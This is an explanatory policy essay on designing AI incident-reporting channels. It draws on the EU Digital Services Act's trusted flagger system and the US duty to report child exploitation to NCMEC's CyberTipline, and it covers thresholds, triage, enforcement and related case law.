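# Trusted flaggers and mandatory reporting as models for AI incident oversight

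## How a reporting channel works: notices, duties to report and clearinghouses

A reporting channel lets someone who has seen a danger tell someone who can act on it. Airlines, hospitals and nuclear plants all have them. Artificial intelligence (AI) has a few, most of them recent. Designing one means deciding who must or may report a dangerous AI model, or a dangerous person using one, who receives the report, and what happens next.

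The European Union and the United States handle reports of illegal material online in different ways. In the EU, a trusted flagger is an organisation that a national authority has certified under Article 22 of the Digital Services Act, the EU's law on the duties of online services. When a trusted flagger alerts a platform to illegal content, the platform must give the alert priority. National authorities had certified 90 trusted flaggers in 22 member states by 6 November 2026, according to *EU Border Agency Frontex Tests the Limits of Europe's Trusted Flagger Rules* (Jahangir, 2026). In the United States, online companies that learn of child sexual exploitation on their services must report it to the CyberTipline, run by the nonprofit National Center for Missing and Exploited Children (NCMEC). The CyberTipline received 21.3 million reports in 2025, according to NCMEC's *2025 CyberTipline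 Report*.

### From detection to feedback

Any reporting channel has five steps: detection, threshold, report, triage, and action with feedback. In a hypothetical case, a user gives a company's public chatbot a colleague's name and workplace and asks how much of a common medicine would make the colleague seriously ill, and the chatbot answers the question.

Before an incident can be reported, a person or a program has to notice it. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues, 2026) describes how AI companies rely heavily on classifiers, which are programs that screen messages in real time, and also run slower checks on stored conversations. In the invented case, a classifier flags the exchange. But automated monitoring misses a good deal, especially harm that appears far from the company's own servers. If the colleague fell ill, a doctor would see it but the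 company would not. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) similarly notes that citizens, journalists, academics and civil society groups are often the first to spot harm from technology in general.

An employee now reads the flagged exchange and decides whether it is serious enough to pass on, since the user may only be plotting a crime novel. The reporting threshold is the degree of certainty, severity or urgency at which a report goes out. Drawing on nine safety-critical industries, Wei and Heim (2025), in *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI*, recommend thresholds that catch most new hazards without overwhelming the recipient. They also warn that a vague threshold makes it easier for companies to withhold information. In their example, American carmakers faced unclear rules about which defect documents to hand over. The carmakers told the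 regulator that the problems were unrelated to safety, and one of them later recalled cars for the faults the regulator had identified.

Suppose the employee decides that the threat looks real and writes a report. To be actionable, the report must contain enough information for its recipient to take a next step. In this case, that means the exchange itself, the time, the account's email address, and an IP address that points to a town. Without the IP address, no police force would know that the case belongs to it. But a full report takes time to assemble, and the poisoning could happen before it is finished. For severe AI incidents, Wei and Heim suggest a phased report, in which the company sends a short notification soon after discovery and adds details as it investigates.

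In triage, the recipient decides which reports to handle first and which to set aside. At the CyberTipline, NCMEC staff label images and videos by content and by the apparent age of the children. Software recognises these files if they are reported again, so analysts can concentrate on new material. NCMEC also classes each report as a "referral", which has enough information for the police to act on, or as "informational", which has too little or concerns widely circulated imagery that companies have already reported many times. A report like the invented example, with a named target and a likely location, would go near the top of most queues.

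After receiving a report, police might visit the user and find that they were either planning a crime or writing fiction. If the company learns which it was, it can adjust its threshold for reporting. Otherwise, it will probably keep sending the same kind of report. NCMEC notifies companies whose reports consistently lack substance, but that feedback is about whether the reports were complete. The police find out whether the suspicion was correct, and the company may never learn the answer.

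How the recipient uses a report also affects who is willing to send one. Wei and Heim separate two purposes of reporting, learning from failures and holding someone responsible for them. They find that a single channel rarely serves both, because a company that expects a fine will withhold information it might otherwise have volunteered. The usual model for learning is the US Aviation Safety Reporting System. The aviation regulator has NASA run it, and NASA has no power over airlines. NASA removes identifying details, and with some exceptions the regulator cannot use the reports to punish anyone. NASA also ran a close copy of the system for American railways, but few companies joined, which shows that a good design can still fail if too few are willing to report.

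Some accounts use fewer steps. *Infrastructure for AI Agents* (2025), which deals with AI systems that carry out tasks on their own, has three: collecting information and filing reports, filtering out spurious reports, and analysing and responding to the rest. This section separates threshold from triage because the sender sets the threshold and the recipient does the triage, and each can make the other's work much harder.

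### Who tells whom, and who decides

A trusted flagger sends a platform a notice saying that it believes a specific item on the service is illegal. According to the European Commission's *Trusted flaggers under the Digital Services Act (DSA)*, the decision is entirely the platform's, and it must assess the notice and remove the content only where that is justified. Certain public authorities can order removal under the DSA, but a flagger's notice does not require it. The national authority that certifies flaggers, the Digital Services Coordinator, chooses whose notices get priority, but the notices themselves go to the platform.

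A mandated report comes from a company, which the law requires to report once it knows of a defined event. In the American child protection system, the company reports to the National Center for Missing & Exploited Children (NCMEC), which passes the report to the police, who decide what to do. NCMEC acts as a clearinghouse, a central body that receives reports, sorts them, adds information and passes them to those who can act. Other fields use clearinghouses too. Wei and Heim describe the US Coast Guard's National Response Center, which takes in reports of pollution, railway accidents and suspicious activity at sea through one point of contact and routes each to the right agency, so the person reporting does not need to know which agency that is.

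A clearinghouse can be designed to pass on every report or to withhold some. The American statute, reproduced in PolicyRisk's *§2258A Reporting Requirements of Providers*, requires NCMEC to make each company report available to at least one law enforcement agency after reviewing it. Triage at the CyberTipline therefore ranks the reports without reducing their number. A clearinghouse that could discard weak reports would save the police some work, but it would also be responsible for the reports it discarded.

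Europe and the United States both use notices to companies and reports from companies. Article 18 of the Digital Services Act obliges hosting companies to alert police or judicial authorities when they become aware of information suggesting a crime that threatens someone's life or safety. The European Commission's *European Board for Digital Services adopts good practices* includes preparations for a school shooting among its examples. Like the American duty, this one runs from company to state, but the company has to work out for itself which member state is concerned. NCMEC also sends messages in the other direction, asking platforms that host abusive images to review and remove them. The company may weigh such a request for itself, as it would a notice from any other outsider.

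In the invented case, reports could go to the company or come from it. A poisons information centre that came across the chatbot's answer could tell the company, which would decide whether to change anything. The company could also tell the police about its user. A platform that acts on a mistaken notice takes down a lawful post, perhaps only until someone complains, whereas police who act on a mistaken report may turn up at an innocent person's door.

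### A right to priority and a duty to report

A priority rule requires the recipient of a notice to handle it ahead of others, while a duty to report requires the sender to submit one. The two are easy to confuse because both speed up warnings.

Article 22 gives trusted flaggers a right to priority for their notices. According to *Trusted flaggers*, a page from the Irish media regulator Coimisiún na Meán, platforms must process and decide on these notices "without undue delay" if the flagger is acting within its designated area of expertise. A copyright body therefore gets no priority when it reports terrorist content. The European Commission justifies the priority on the grounds that it expects expert notices to be accurate more often than those of an average user. The article does not require a flagger to report any particular post.

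The American statute requires a company to report an apparent offence as soon as reasonably possible after it gains actual knowledge of the facts. The company may, but need not, report signs that an offence involving abuse imagery is planned or imminent. The copy of the statute on PolicyRisk includes an express statement that companies need not monitor users or search for offences, so a company that never looks will have less to report. The section does not require the police to open an investigation or to read reports in any particular order. NCMEC's triage helps the police decide which reports to read first, but the reporting company has no right to it.

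Wei and Heim find that in other industries, reporting is generally mandatory for serious harm, such as deaths and grave injuries. Voluntary channels cover near misses, meaning events that could have caused harm but did not, and the observations of staff, users and bystanders. Laws on AI incidents place reporting duties on the organisations that develop, provide or deploy the systems, so an outside researcher who discovers that a chatbot will help with a poisoning may report it but usually doesn't have to. Without a rule that gives such reports priority, the researcher's email joins the general queue of complaints.

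### Reports about content, users and models

A report can be about an item of content, a user, or a model, and the invented case could prompt all three kinds. If the user posts the chatbot's answer on a public forum, a flagger could submit a notice about the post. The user may be a danger to a colleague. The model that gave the answer may give it to the next person who asks.

The older channels carry reports about content and about users. A trusted flagger's notice concerns a piece of content, and the remedy is to take it down. A CyberTipline report often begins with a piece of content too, but the remedy is an investigation, and the report is useful to the police mainly for its information about a person. Under the statute, a company may include details such as email and internet addresses, payment information and location.

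Removing a post or arresting a user leaves the model unchanged. Someone has to retrain the model, tighten its safeguards or restrict access to it. For the largest systems, this is usually the job of a frontier developer, a company that trains the most capable general-purpose AI models. Problems with a model are also harder to prove. A chatbot may refuse a question several times and then answer it, so one bad reply shows that a failure is possible but not how common it is. Wei and Heim distinguish a flaw, which is a condition of the system, from an incident, which is an event. A report about a model can concern either of these, or a dangerous capability, which is something a model can do that would enable severe harm, whether or not anyone has used it.

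The older channels fit AI models worst in what triggers a report. Illegal content triggers a trusted flagger's notice, and an apparent breach of listed criminal provisions triggers the American duty. A dangerous capability is neither, so a channel for models needs its own trigger, and lawmakers have begun to write some. An AI incident is, broadly, an event in which an AI system causes or contributes to harm, and each law sets its own narrower definition. These definitions don't settle every case. Sidhu and colleagues ask whether a failure that recurs across many deployments of one model is a single incident or many. They also point out that the signs of trouble may be scattered among the developer, its cloud provider and the firms that build products on the model, so that no one company sees them all.

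A channel's existence on paper is weak evidence that it works. *Frontier AI Safety and Governance 2026* (2026) applies five criteria to official arrangements for AI incidents. They are an official channel, a formal obligation to report, explicit coverage of near misses or other precursors of major risks, arrangements for passing information between institutions or to the public, and published official records of specific incidents since 2024. Only the last requires evidence of use.

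A reporting channel in daily use can still fail through volume overload, false reports or capture. Volume overload occurs when more reports arrive than the recipient can sort in time to act on the urgent ones. A false report is one whose central claim is wrong, whether through machine error, misjudged context or deliberate falsehood. Capture occurs when a reporter or recipient comes to serve the interests of a government, a company or a pressure group. A higher threshold for reporting should reduce both overload and false reports, but more dangers would be missed. It does not reduce capture, which depends on who is entitled to send reports and who receives them.

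## Trusted flagger status under the Digital Services Act

Online platforms gave priority to reports from selected outsiders well before any law required it. *Publication of a study on trusted flaggers and Commission's draft guidelines* (Radel-Cormann, 2026) reports that a European Commission study of May 2026 identified 47 such voluntary schemes, 31 of them run by platforms, including YouTube's Priority Flagger Program. The study also found that organisers often chose members by reputation. Article 22 of the Digital Services Act added a status that a public authority awards on stated conditions and that every platform within the article's scope must honour.

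### Conditions, application and area of expertise

The European Union's *Digital Services Act* (2022) requires applicants for trusted flagger status to meet three conditions. The first is particular expertise and competence in detecting, identifying and notifying illegal content. The second is independence from online platforms. The Act does not require independence from anyone else, so a firm that film studios pay to find pirated copies can qualify. The third is that the applicant submits its notices diligently, accurately and objectively. An organisation that has submitted notices for years can cite its record as evidence, but a new one has little to show except its written procedures.

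Applications go to the Digital Services Coordinator of the member state where the applicant is established. In Ireland that is the media regulator, Coimisiún na Meán, which accepts applications from charities, trade associations, trade unions, fact-checking networks, private companies and public bodies that are not regulators, but not from individuals. It grants the status for three years. Status granted in one member state applies across the EU, so notices from an anti-piracy firm certified in Lithuania get priority at a platform based in Dublin. Small platforms are generally exempt from the duty to prioritise trusted flaggers' notices.

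A trusted flagger's notices get priority only within its designated area of expertise. Some areas are narrow. The Central Bank of Ireland covers financial fraud and scams, including offers of financial services by unauthorised firms, and the French arm of the animal charity IFAW covers only animal welfare. Others are broad, such as that of e-Enfance, a French child protection association, for which the European Commission lists eight areas ranging from cyber violence to illegal products.

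### From notice to decision

Trusted flaggers send notices through the same mechanism that Article 16 requires hosting companies to provide for everyone. Suppose the Central Bank of Ireland finds an advertisement for a fake investment fund. Its notice should give the exact web address and explain why the advertisement is illegal, in this case because the advertiser is not authorised to sell investments. It should also include the bank's name and email address, and a statement that the bank believes in good faith that the notice is accurate and complete. The platform confirms receipt and later tells the bank its decision.

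Article 16 requires platforms to handle every notice in a timely, diligent, non-arbitrary and objective manner. Article 22 also requires them to give trusted flaggers' notices priority and process them without undue delay, but neither article sets a deadline in hours or days.

A platform can give trusted flaggers' notices priority and still not process them without undue delay, or the reverse. If ordinary users wait a month for an answer and the central bank waits three weeks, the bank has had priority, but three weeks is a long time to leave a fraudulent advertisement running. If everybody gets an answer within a day, there is no undue delay, but the bank has gained nothing from its status. Under the Commission's draft guidelines, published in May 2026, platforms should on average process trusted flaggers' notices faster than other notices about the same type of illegal content. BVDW (2026),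 the German digital industry's association, objects that a few complicated cases can distort an average, and proposes the median. The objection is reasonable, because a platform that decides nine notices in one day each and a tenth in 41 days has an average of five days and a median of one.

Urgent reports also take precedence over less urgent ones from trusted flaggers. Under the draft, a platform should deal promptly with threats to life or safety no matter who reports them, and BVDW agrees.

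A trusted flagger cannot order removal, so any pressure on the platform to remove content comes from the general rules on liability. A notice from anyone gives the company actual knowledge of illegal content if it would let a diligent company see that the content is illegal without a detailed legal examination. A company that then leaves the content up can lose its protection from liability. The central bank's notice about the fake fund might well have this effect, as might an equally clear notice from a customer who had lost money.

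### Yearly reports and loss of status

A flagger must publish a report at least once a year on the notices it has sent, and send a copy to its coordinator. The report breaks the notices down by platform, type of content and action the platform took. The flagger must also explain in the report how it protects its independence.

Suspension usually begins with a report from a platform. If a flagger sends a platform a significant number of imprecise, inaccurate or poorly substantiated notices, the platform must pass the evidence to the coordinator that awarded the status, including any evidence from users' complaints about removals. If the coordinator finds legitimate reasons to investigate, it suspends the flagger's status until the investigation ends. If it concludes that the flagger no longer meets the three conditions, it gives the flagger a chance to respond before revoking the status. The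 coordinator can also open an investigation on its own initiative or after a tip from someone else.

A flagger can therefore lose its priority for a time before anyone has established that it did something wrong. This protects platforms and their users from careless flaggers, but also gives platforms some leverage over flaggers they find troublesome, although the coordinator decides whether to open an investigation. The Act does not define a "significant number" of bad notices. Ten would be more worrying from a charity that sends fifty notices a year than from an anti-piracy firm that sends fifty thousand. Euroconsumers (2026), a group of consumer organisations, wants the guidelines to distinguish first-time concerns from repeated failures, and to guarantee flaggers the reasons for a proposed revocation and reasonable time to respond.

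### Ninety flaggers and a thousandth of the notices

The earliest trusted flagger on the Commission's list is a Finnish copyright body, which received the status in March 2024. The total had passed 70 by late May 2026 and reached 90 in early November. Jahangir describes a mix of child protection hotlines, anti-discrimination groups, fact-checkers, consumer organisations, copyright holders and private anti-piracy firms. A few are public bodies, including financial supervisors in Austria, Belgium, Ireland and Portugal. None is a police force or an EU agency, though the Commission has proposed that the border agency Frontex should apply.

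On the European Commission's list as it stood in April 2026, intellectual property, the protection of minors, scams and fraud, cyber violence and illegal speech were each an area of expertise for about a third of the organisations, and many organisations covered several. The number of flaggers in each country bears little relation to its population. Italy had at least ten on that list and Germany four. Ireland, where many of the largest platforms have their European headquarters, had only its central bank until the regulator added a Jewish representative body, a music rights organisation and an internet hotline, according to Telecompaper's *Irish regulator awards Trusted Flagger status to three groups*. Because the status is valid everywhere, the imbalance matters less than it seems to, though it matters more where a notice depends on local language or national law.

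Trusted flaggers send only about 0.1% of the notices that very large online platforms (those with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU) receive, according to a Commission figure that Euroconsumers cites. BVDW reports that many smaller platforms get hardly any notices from trusted flaggers and some have never had one. Because the share is so small, giving these notices priority should hardly delay the others. It also means that nearly all outside reports of illegal content come from people with no special status.

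The Commission maintains that flaggers matter more than their numbers suggest because their notices are of higher quality. Their share of notices cannot confirm or refute this, since it does not show how many notices led to a removal. Notices are also a slightly odd unit to count. Flaggers report that one investigation can produce several notices because a platform's form limits the number of links.

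The Act's preamble says the number of trusted flaggers should stay limited so that the status keeps its value, but Euroconsumers wants more consumer organisations to have it. Trusted flaggers submit a thousandth of all notices at the largest platforms, so there seems to be room for more of these organisations there.

### What flaggers say about the work

*There is literally zero funding* (Sekwenz, Beadle and Parkin, 2026) is the closest look at how flaggers work. On 30 October 2025, the researchers emailed all 46 organisations then on the public list. Seven agreed to take part, and the researchers interviewed eight people from these organisations, spending about an hour with each organisation. They also studied the organisations' websites and held a 90-minute online workshop with seven people from five of the organisations.

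Seven organisations out of 46 is a small sample, and those with grievances may have been the most likely to reply. The researchers sent no reminders and did not interview platforms or regulators. However, the last two interviews raised no new themes. Nobody at the workshop disputed the themes, but that adds little because the participants came from the organisations that had supplied the themes.

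Trusted flagger status gives an organisation a legal role but no funding. One organisation in the study spent six to seven months and more than 200 staff hours on its application. Coordinators asked for financial and organisational records and proof of legal and language skills, and workshop participants found that requirements differed between countries. Once certified, the same organisation assigned flagging to whoever had time that week. Another had no budget for work under the Act, so a researcher did it on top of other duties. One interviewee knew of organisations that had decided not to apply because they would not be paid for the work.

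This probably affects who becomes a flagger. A trade body can charge the cost to its members, who gain directly when a platform removes a pirated film, while a charity that flags abuse of a small minority has nobody to charge. Sekwenz and colleagues expect some causes to go without a flagger for this reason. The large number of copyright bodies on the Commission's list is consistent with that, although copyright holders also had plenty of practice at sending notices before the Act.

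Most of the work comes after someone has found the illegal post. One interviewee described collecting and storing the evidence, writing the report, logging it, splitting it to fit the platform's form and submitting the parts. Staff then record the times of the confirmation emails in a spreadsheet and repeatedly check whether the post is still up. The organisation needs these records to write its yearly report. Several flaggers use software, some of it based on AI, to scan platforms for likely violations, which staff then review. One flagger requires two people to check every item. Another worried that if a case went to court, the platform would try to discredit evidence the flagger had gathered without pay.

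Each platform has its own reporting form, and this caused much of the frustration. Meta accepted 20 web addresses at a time. Another platform accepted ten, through a link that expired after an hour and then had to be requested again. One platform required a personal phone number to open an account, which is awkward for an organisation whose staff already have private accounts. For at least one flagger, the statutory route was slower than the informal one. An interviewee there said that before the Act, the organisation had simply sent emails and platforms had more or less reacted to them.

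Flaggers' relations with platforms varied a good deal. One organisation that deals with consumer and product cases spoke to platforms daily and reported a very high success rate, explaining that intellectual property infringements are more clear-cut than political content. Others described platforms that asked for the same information twice and then stopped answering. One had cited specific laws in its notices, and the platforms replied that the posts did not breach their terms of service, which does not address whether the posts were legal. A high rejection rate should therefore not by itself count as evidence of inaccuracy when a coordinator considers suspending a flagger. A flagger working on hate speech will probably have more notices rejected than one working on counterfeit handbags, even if both are equally careful.

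The Federation of German Consumer Organisations (vzbv), a trusted flagger since June 2025, has had similar trouble. It reported a Facebook seller who posed as an animal sanctuary close to bankruptcy and offered "handmade" cow-shaped shoes for €25 that cost €3 on the marketplace Temu. Facebook took seven days to react, according to heise online's *Digital Services Act*. Instagram, Amazon, Facebook and eBay generally responded to the federation's notices, but AliExpress deleted nothing after any of the three it received in 2025, one of which concerned a children's toy banned from sale in the EU. The federation has complained to the German coordinator about Google, which did not answer heise online's questions. In 2026 it also began passing some cases to its lawyers, who can send formal warning letters as they did before the Act.

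Three notices are too few to judge AliExpress. A broader source is the public database in which platforms record their reasons for removing or restricting content, including whether a trusted flagger's notice prompted the decision. But when Sekwenz and colleagues showed their interviewees the data, several could not match it to their own work. One had sent dozens of reports and thought that fewer than ten appeared. Platforms may be removing flagged posts for breaching their terms of service and recording them that way, as one flagger suggested. If so, the database undercounts the decisions that flaggers' notices prompt.

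Even the speed of a decision is hard to measure. Flaggers at the workshop disagreed about whether to measure from when they submit a notice or from when the platform acknowledges it. Platforms never acknowledge some notices, and they may deal with a long list of links in batches. Sekwenz and colleagues nevertheless conclude that the status makes platforms act faster and more often. Some of their interviewees would agree, but supporting the claim would require comparing flaggers' notices with anyone else's, which the study did not do.

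### The draft guidelines and the platforms' objections

The European Commission published its *Study supporting the implementation of the trusted flaggers mechanism* together with its draft guidelines on 29 May 2026. The study drew on interviews, desk research and the available statistics. It mapped the voluntary schemes, identified possible templates for flaggers' reports and recommended ways to put Article 22 into practice.

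The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on trusted flaggers* (2026) would settle how coordinators award, suspend and revoke the status, how platforms should give priority to flaggers' notices, and what flaggers should put in their yearly reports. The consultation closed on 10 July. The Commission planned to adopt a final version in the second half of 2026, but Jahangir still described the guidelines as a draft on 18 November.

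The draft would make applying easier by providing a common application form and instructing coordinators not to ask for more evidence than they need. Platform funding would not in itself disqualify an applicant, whereas one flagger interviewed by Sekwenz and colleagues had to show that it took no money from platforms, or only negligible amounts. This change could ease the shortage of money, at some risk to the independence that the second condition is meant to protect. The draft is stricter about public bodies and advises against giving the status to authorities that can order removals.

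The recommendations in the chapter on handling notices address many of the flaggers' complaints. Platforms should have a staffed contact point for flaggers and a standard way of registering them. They should let flaggers submit notices through an API, which lets one computer system send data directly to another, so that flaggers don't have to paste links into a form twenty at a time. Flaggers should also be able to retrieve data on their past notices, which would reduce their need for spreadsheets.

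BVDW objects to most of this chapter. It argues that Article 22 requires a result and lets platforms choose how to achieve it. It says an API makes sense for a company that receives thousands of notices, but not for one that has never received any. It also objects that letting flaggers retrieve old notices would shift the burden of their yearly reports onto platforms. Finally, it warns that priority will mean little if too many things have it, since the draft would have platforms put flaggers first, put urgent cases first whoever sends them, and keep processing times balanced across types of illegal content.

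BVDW is largely right on the legal point. Article 22 expressly provides for guidelines on the conditions for the status and on suspension and revocation, but not on the duty to give priority, which is in a different paragraph. BVDW acknowledges that the guidelines are not binding in any case, and its main concern is that regulators and auditors will treat them as a checklist. The flaggers have the opposite problem, since a platform could ignore the advice on APIs and still claim to comply with the law. The Act also requires the Commission to promote technical standards for flaggers' notices, but those would be voluntary too, so a platform that prefers its own form will probably be able to keep it.

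Some of the platforms' complaints should be easy to fix. The draft does not specify whether priority begins when a coordinator awards the status or when the flagger appears in the Commission's public database. It also does not require the Commission to tell platforms about new flaggers, suspensions or changes to an area of expertise. A platform that does not check the database could keep prioritising notices from an organisation that a coordinator had suspended for inaccurate notices. BVDW asks for automatic alerts, which would also save new flaggers from having to introduce themselves to every platform.

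### An expert notice outside the designated area

CERT.LV, Latvia's cyber incident response institution, became a trusted flagger on 25 March 2026. The European Commission's list gives cyber violence as its only area of expertise. Phishing is routine work for a team like this, but it falls under scams and fraud, a separate category on the list. Article 22 would therefore give no priority to a CERT.LV notice about a post that leads to a fake bank login page, however good the notice is.

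The notice is still valid. The platform must handle it as diligently as any other, and a clear enough explanation gives the platform actual knowledge of the page. The platform may also choose to put it first, because the Act's preamble lets companies give similar treatment to people and organisations without trusted flagger status. Otherwise, CERT.LV could pass the link to a trusted flagger whose area includes scams, but the page would keep collecting passwords in the meantime. It could also ask the Latvian coordinator to widen its own area, but that would help only with later cases.

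The limit makes sense because the coordinator examined evidence of competence in one area, and skill in one area does not guarantee skill in another. A music rights society that is good at recognising stolen recordings may be bad at judging whether a joke amounts to incitement. Without the limit, an organisation could also win certification in an uncontroversial field and then use its priority in a contested one.

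The result is poor in CERT.LV's case because its registered area of expertise is narrower than its actual expertise. Wider areas would help, provided that coordinators check the applicant's competence in each. Some applicants may already be registering more broadly for this reason, since three of the seven organisations that Sekwenz and colleagues studied had registered more areas of expertise than their websites mentioned.

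The areas also overlap. A fake login page that copies the bank's logo probably infringes a trademark, so a flagger for intellectual property could report it and receive priority. The draft guidelines call for platforms to use a common list of categories, which would at least make such cases more consistent. BVDW opposes any obligation to build that list into platforms' forms.

CERT.LV would risk little by sending its notice through the ordinary route. Flaggers can be suspended for imprecise, inaccurate or poorly substantiated notices, and an accurate notice about phishing is none of these. Yet the flaggers whom Sekwenz and colleagues interviewed said they could not act beyond their mandate, even when someone brought them a case, and one added that there was already too much to do within it. Under the Act, a flagger's designated area limits only which notices get priority, but flaggers seem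 to treat it as a limit on what they may report.

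## The legal duty to report child exploitation to the CyberTipline

Trusted flaggers look for illegal posts and report them to companies, whereas section 2258A of title 18 of the United States Code requires companies themselves to report the child sexual exploitation they learn about to the CyberTipline. The law lets companies decide whether to look for it. Congress left them that choice for a constitutional reason, and courts still disagree about what the police may do with the reports.

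### Who must report, and what

The duty applies to providers of electronic communication services, such as email and messaging, and of remote computing services, such as cloud storage. Foreign companies can register voluntarily, and NCMEC says 23% of its more than 2,000 registered companies are based outside the United States.

The U.S. Code's *Reporting requirements of providers* requires a company to report once it has actual knowledge of facts from which a listed offence is apparent. The main offences are producing, distributing or possessing child sexual abuse material (CSAM), trafficking a child for sex, and enticing a child into sexual activity. The offence need only be apparent, so a moderator who opens a video of a child being abused does not have to establish who filmed it or where. A company that should have known about the video but did not has no duty to report it. In March 2026,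 a federal appeals court added a footnote that favours a broad reading of the duty. The law firm ZwillGen (2026) expects the footnote to help companies resist attempts to narrow their discretion over what to report.

The report must contain the facts and the company's contact details. The company has "sole discretion" over whether to include almost anything else that would help the police, such as the user's identity and location, the time of the upload, the images themselves and the surrounding conversation. A company can therefore comply with the law by sending a report that nobody can act on. According to the U.S. Code's amendment notes, Congress made a small change in December 2025 that requires NCMEC to pass on any supplemental data in a report along with the report itself, but does not require companies to supply more.

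The Attorney General enforces the duty, and a company faces a fine only if it knowingly and wilfully fails to report. For a company with at least 100 million monthly users, the maximum fine is $850,000 for a first failure and $1 million for any later one. For smaller companies, the maximum is $600,000 for a first failure and $850,000 for any later one. These sums are small for the largest platforms, which probably have more to fear from bad publicity.

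The law does not require companies to search for child exploitation, so a company that never scans its service runs little risk of a fine. Just over 300 companies submitted reports in 2025, and five of them accounted for more than 75% of the total. Some companies that reported nothing may have had nothing to report, but the figures don't show which of them had looked.

### What the REPORT Act changed

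Congress widened the duty in May 2024 with the *Revising Existing Procedures On Reporting via Technology Act* (2024), known as the REPORT Act. Companies previously had to report only offences involving abuse imagery. The Act added child sex trafficking and online enticement, and allowed NCMEC to issue guidelines on how to recognise them. It also raised the maximum fines, which had been $150,000 for a first failure and $300,000 for later ones.

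Another change gives the police more time by requiring a company to preserve the contents of its report for a year instead of 90 days. In the case covered by Law.co's *United States v. Peter J. Braun* (2026), which reproduces an appeals court opinion, Microsoft and Google reported images in September 2020, but a Wisconsin agent first opened them in January 2021, after a 90-day hold would have expired.

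The Act also protects people from lawsuits and criminal charges when they report abuse images of themselves as children, with exceptions for misconduct. Without that protection, victims might worry that sending NCMEC a copy of an image would break the law. Reports from victims more than doubled in 2025, to over 5,700. The new protection may have contributed, but greater awareness of the CyberTipline or an increase in abuse could also explain the rise.

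The wider duty had a much larger effect on company reports. In 2025, reports of online enticement rose by 158%, to 1.4 million, and reports of child sex trafficking rose by 323%. NCMEC says the Act affected both. According to NCMEC's *The Work Never Stops* (2026), platforms submitted 8,480 trafficking reports in 2023, the last full year before the Act, and 105,877 in 2025, the first full year after it.

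Child trafficking is unlikely to have grown twelvefold in two years. Companies had probably been seeing many of these messages already but had no legal duty to report them. NCMEC considers the new figures a more realistic picture of how many children are trafficked online. They may well be more accurate than the old ones, but they still count reports rather than children. A man who messages thirty children could generate one report or thirty, and a company facing a higher fine may report doubtful conversations that it would previously have ignored.

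Some of the increase in enticement may be real. Reports of financial sextortion, in which an offender obtains a sexual image and demands money, rose by 37% to an average of 137 a day. But these are also reports of enticement, so the same change in the law affected them. A better test would use a measure the Act did not affect, such as a survey that asks teenagers the same questions every year.

### From a hash match to a police force

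Many CyberTipline reports begin with a hash match. A hash is a short string of characters that a computer calculates from a file's data. Identical files produce the same hash, and changing a single pixel in an image produces a different one. A company can compare the hashes of its users' files with those of known abuse images, and a match means a user has a copy of one of them. In *United States v. Brillhart* (2026), the Eleventh Circuit, a federal appeals court, cited an estimate that two different files have about a one in nine quintillion chance of sharing a hash.

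Exact matching misses cropped or resized copies. Companies also use looser fingerprints, such as Microsoft's PhotoDNA, which can recognise altered copies, but the one-in-nine-quintillion figure does not apply to these fingerprints.

A hash match shows that two files are the same, but the judgement that the file is illegal comes from whoever viewed the earlier copy. Google keeps a list of files that its own reviewers have classified as abuse. NCMEC's analysts review a file at least three times before adding its hash to the list they share with companies. At the end of 2025, that list held more than 12.1 million hashes, and 78 companies had chosen to use it.

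The case of Richard Brillhart, a Florida man with a previous conviction, shows how a report reaches the police. In May 2021, Google and Yahoo separately found suspected abuse images in email accounts linked to him. Google's staff had viewed three of the four files the company found, and a hash match identified the fourth. Yahoo's staff had viewed every file the company reported. Both companies sent the files and account details to NCMEC.

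NCMEC analysts label files that are new to them, noting for example whether an image shows violence or an infant. They labelled more than 14.6 million files in 2025. Software that recognises repeats saves them a good deal of work, since only 48% of the images and 28% of the videos that companies submitted that year were unique.

NCMEC then determines which police force should receive the report, often from the IP address. In Brillhart's case, it identified his home and sent the files to an officer in Fort Myers. The officer looked at them and told federal agents, who obtained search warrants. They searched his apartment that September, four months after the companies had flagged the accounts, and found a memory card with 100 abuse images and videos. Six of these matched files sent from his Yahoo account. A jury convicted him, and the Eleventh Circuit upheld the convictions but ordered a new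 sentencing hearing.

For most reports that NCMEC can trace to a state, the recipients include one of the Internet Crimes Against Children Task Forces, which bring together police forces and prosecutors. If NCMEC knows only that the user is in the United States, it makes the report available to federal agencies. In 2025, NCMEC traced 1.9 million reports to a state and about 153,000 only to the United States.

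In 2025, 77% of CyberTipline reports involved users outside the United States, 9% involved users inside it, and 14% had no known origin. Because American companies have customers all over the world, their reporting duty under American law has made NCMEC a clearinghouse for much of the world. NCMEC sends reports to police in 170 countries and territories, and Interpol passes them to some countries where NCMEC has no direct contact. The statute limits this sharing to foreign forces that the Attorney General has designated or that have an established relationship with Interpol or certain American agencies. How police follow up depends on local law and on how many investigators they have.

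NCMEC escalated more than 53,000 reports in 2025 as urgent or as involving a child in imminent danger. That is about one in 400 reports, or 145 a day. Some came with a warning from the company, while NCMEC found others through internal alerts or by reading chats and examining files.

### Why Congress does not require companies to search

The Fourth Amendment to the US Constitution prohibits unreasonable searches by the government, which generally needs a warrant to look through someone's private files. The amendment does not restrict a company that scans its customers' files for its own reasons. But if a company searches as the government's agent, the amendment applies as if the government had done the search.

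If Congress ordered every email provider to scan every mailbox for abuse images, defendants would argue that each scan was a warrantless government search. A court that agreed might exclude the images and any evidence police found by following them up, so the law could help some offenders avoid conviction even though it was intended to catch more of them.

Section 2258A avoids this by requiring companies to report abuse material they find but not to look for it. A defendant could argue that the choice to scan is still not entirely free, because a company that finds such material must report it or risk a fine. But companies have their own reasons for looking. The Fourth Circuit observes that customers would probably leave Google if its services became known as a safe place for abuse material.

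Two federal appeals courts, however, have declined to treat NCMEC as private. In *United States v. Ackerman* (2016), AOL's software flagged one of an email's four attachments, and NCMEC opened the email and all four attachments. In an opinion by Neil Gorsuch, now a Supreme Court justice, the Tenth Circuit held that NCMEC was a governmental entity or agent and that it had gone beyond AOL's search by opening material AOL had not examined.

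In *United States v. Guard*, the Second Circuit (2025) also concluded that NCMEC is a governmental entity. Guard argued that the messaging app Kik had searched his accounts on NCMEC's behalf, but the court refused to exclude the evidence because Kik had acted independently. Mondaq's *Second Circuit Clarifies That Independent Actions Taken By ECSPs* suggests that the finding about NCMEC may still prompt more challenges. If NCMEC is part of the government, its staff may be conducting a search when they open a file, and a company may be conducting one when it scans at NCMEC's request.

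### Files that nobody has opened

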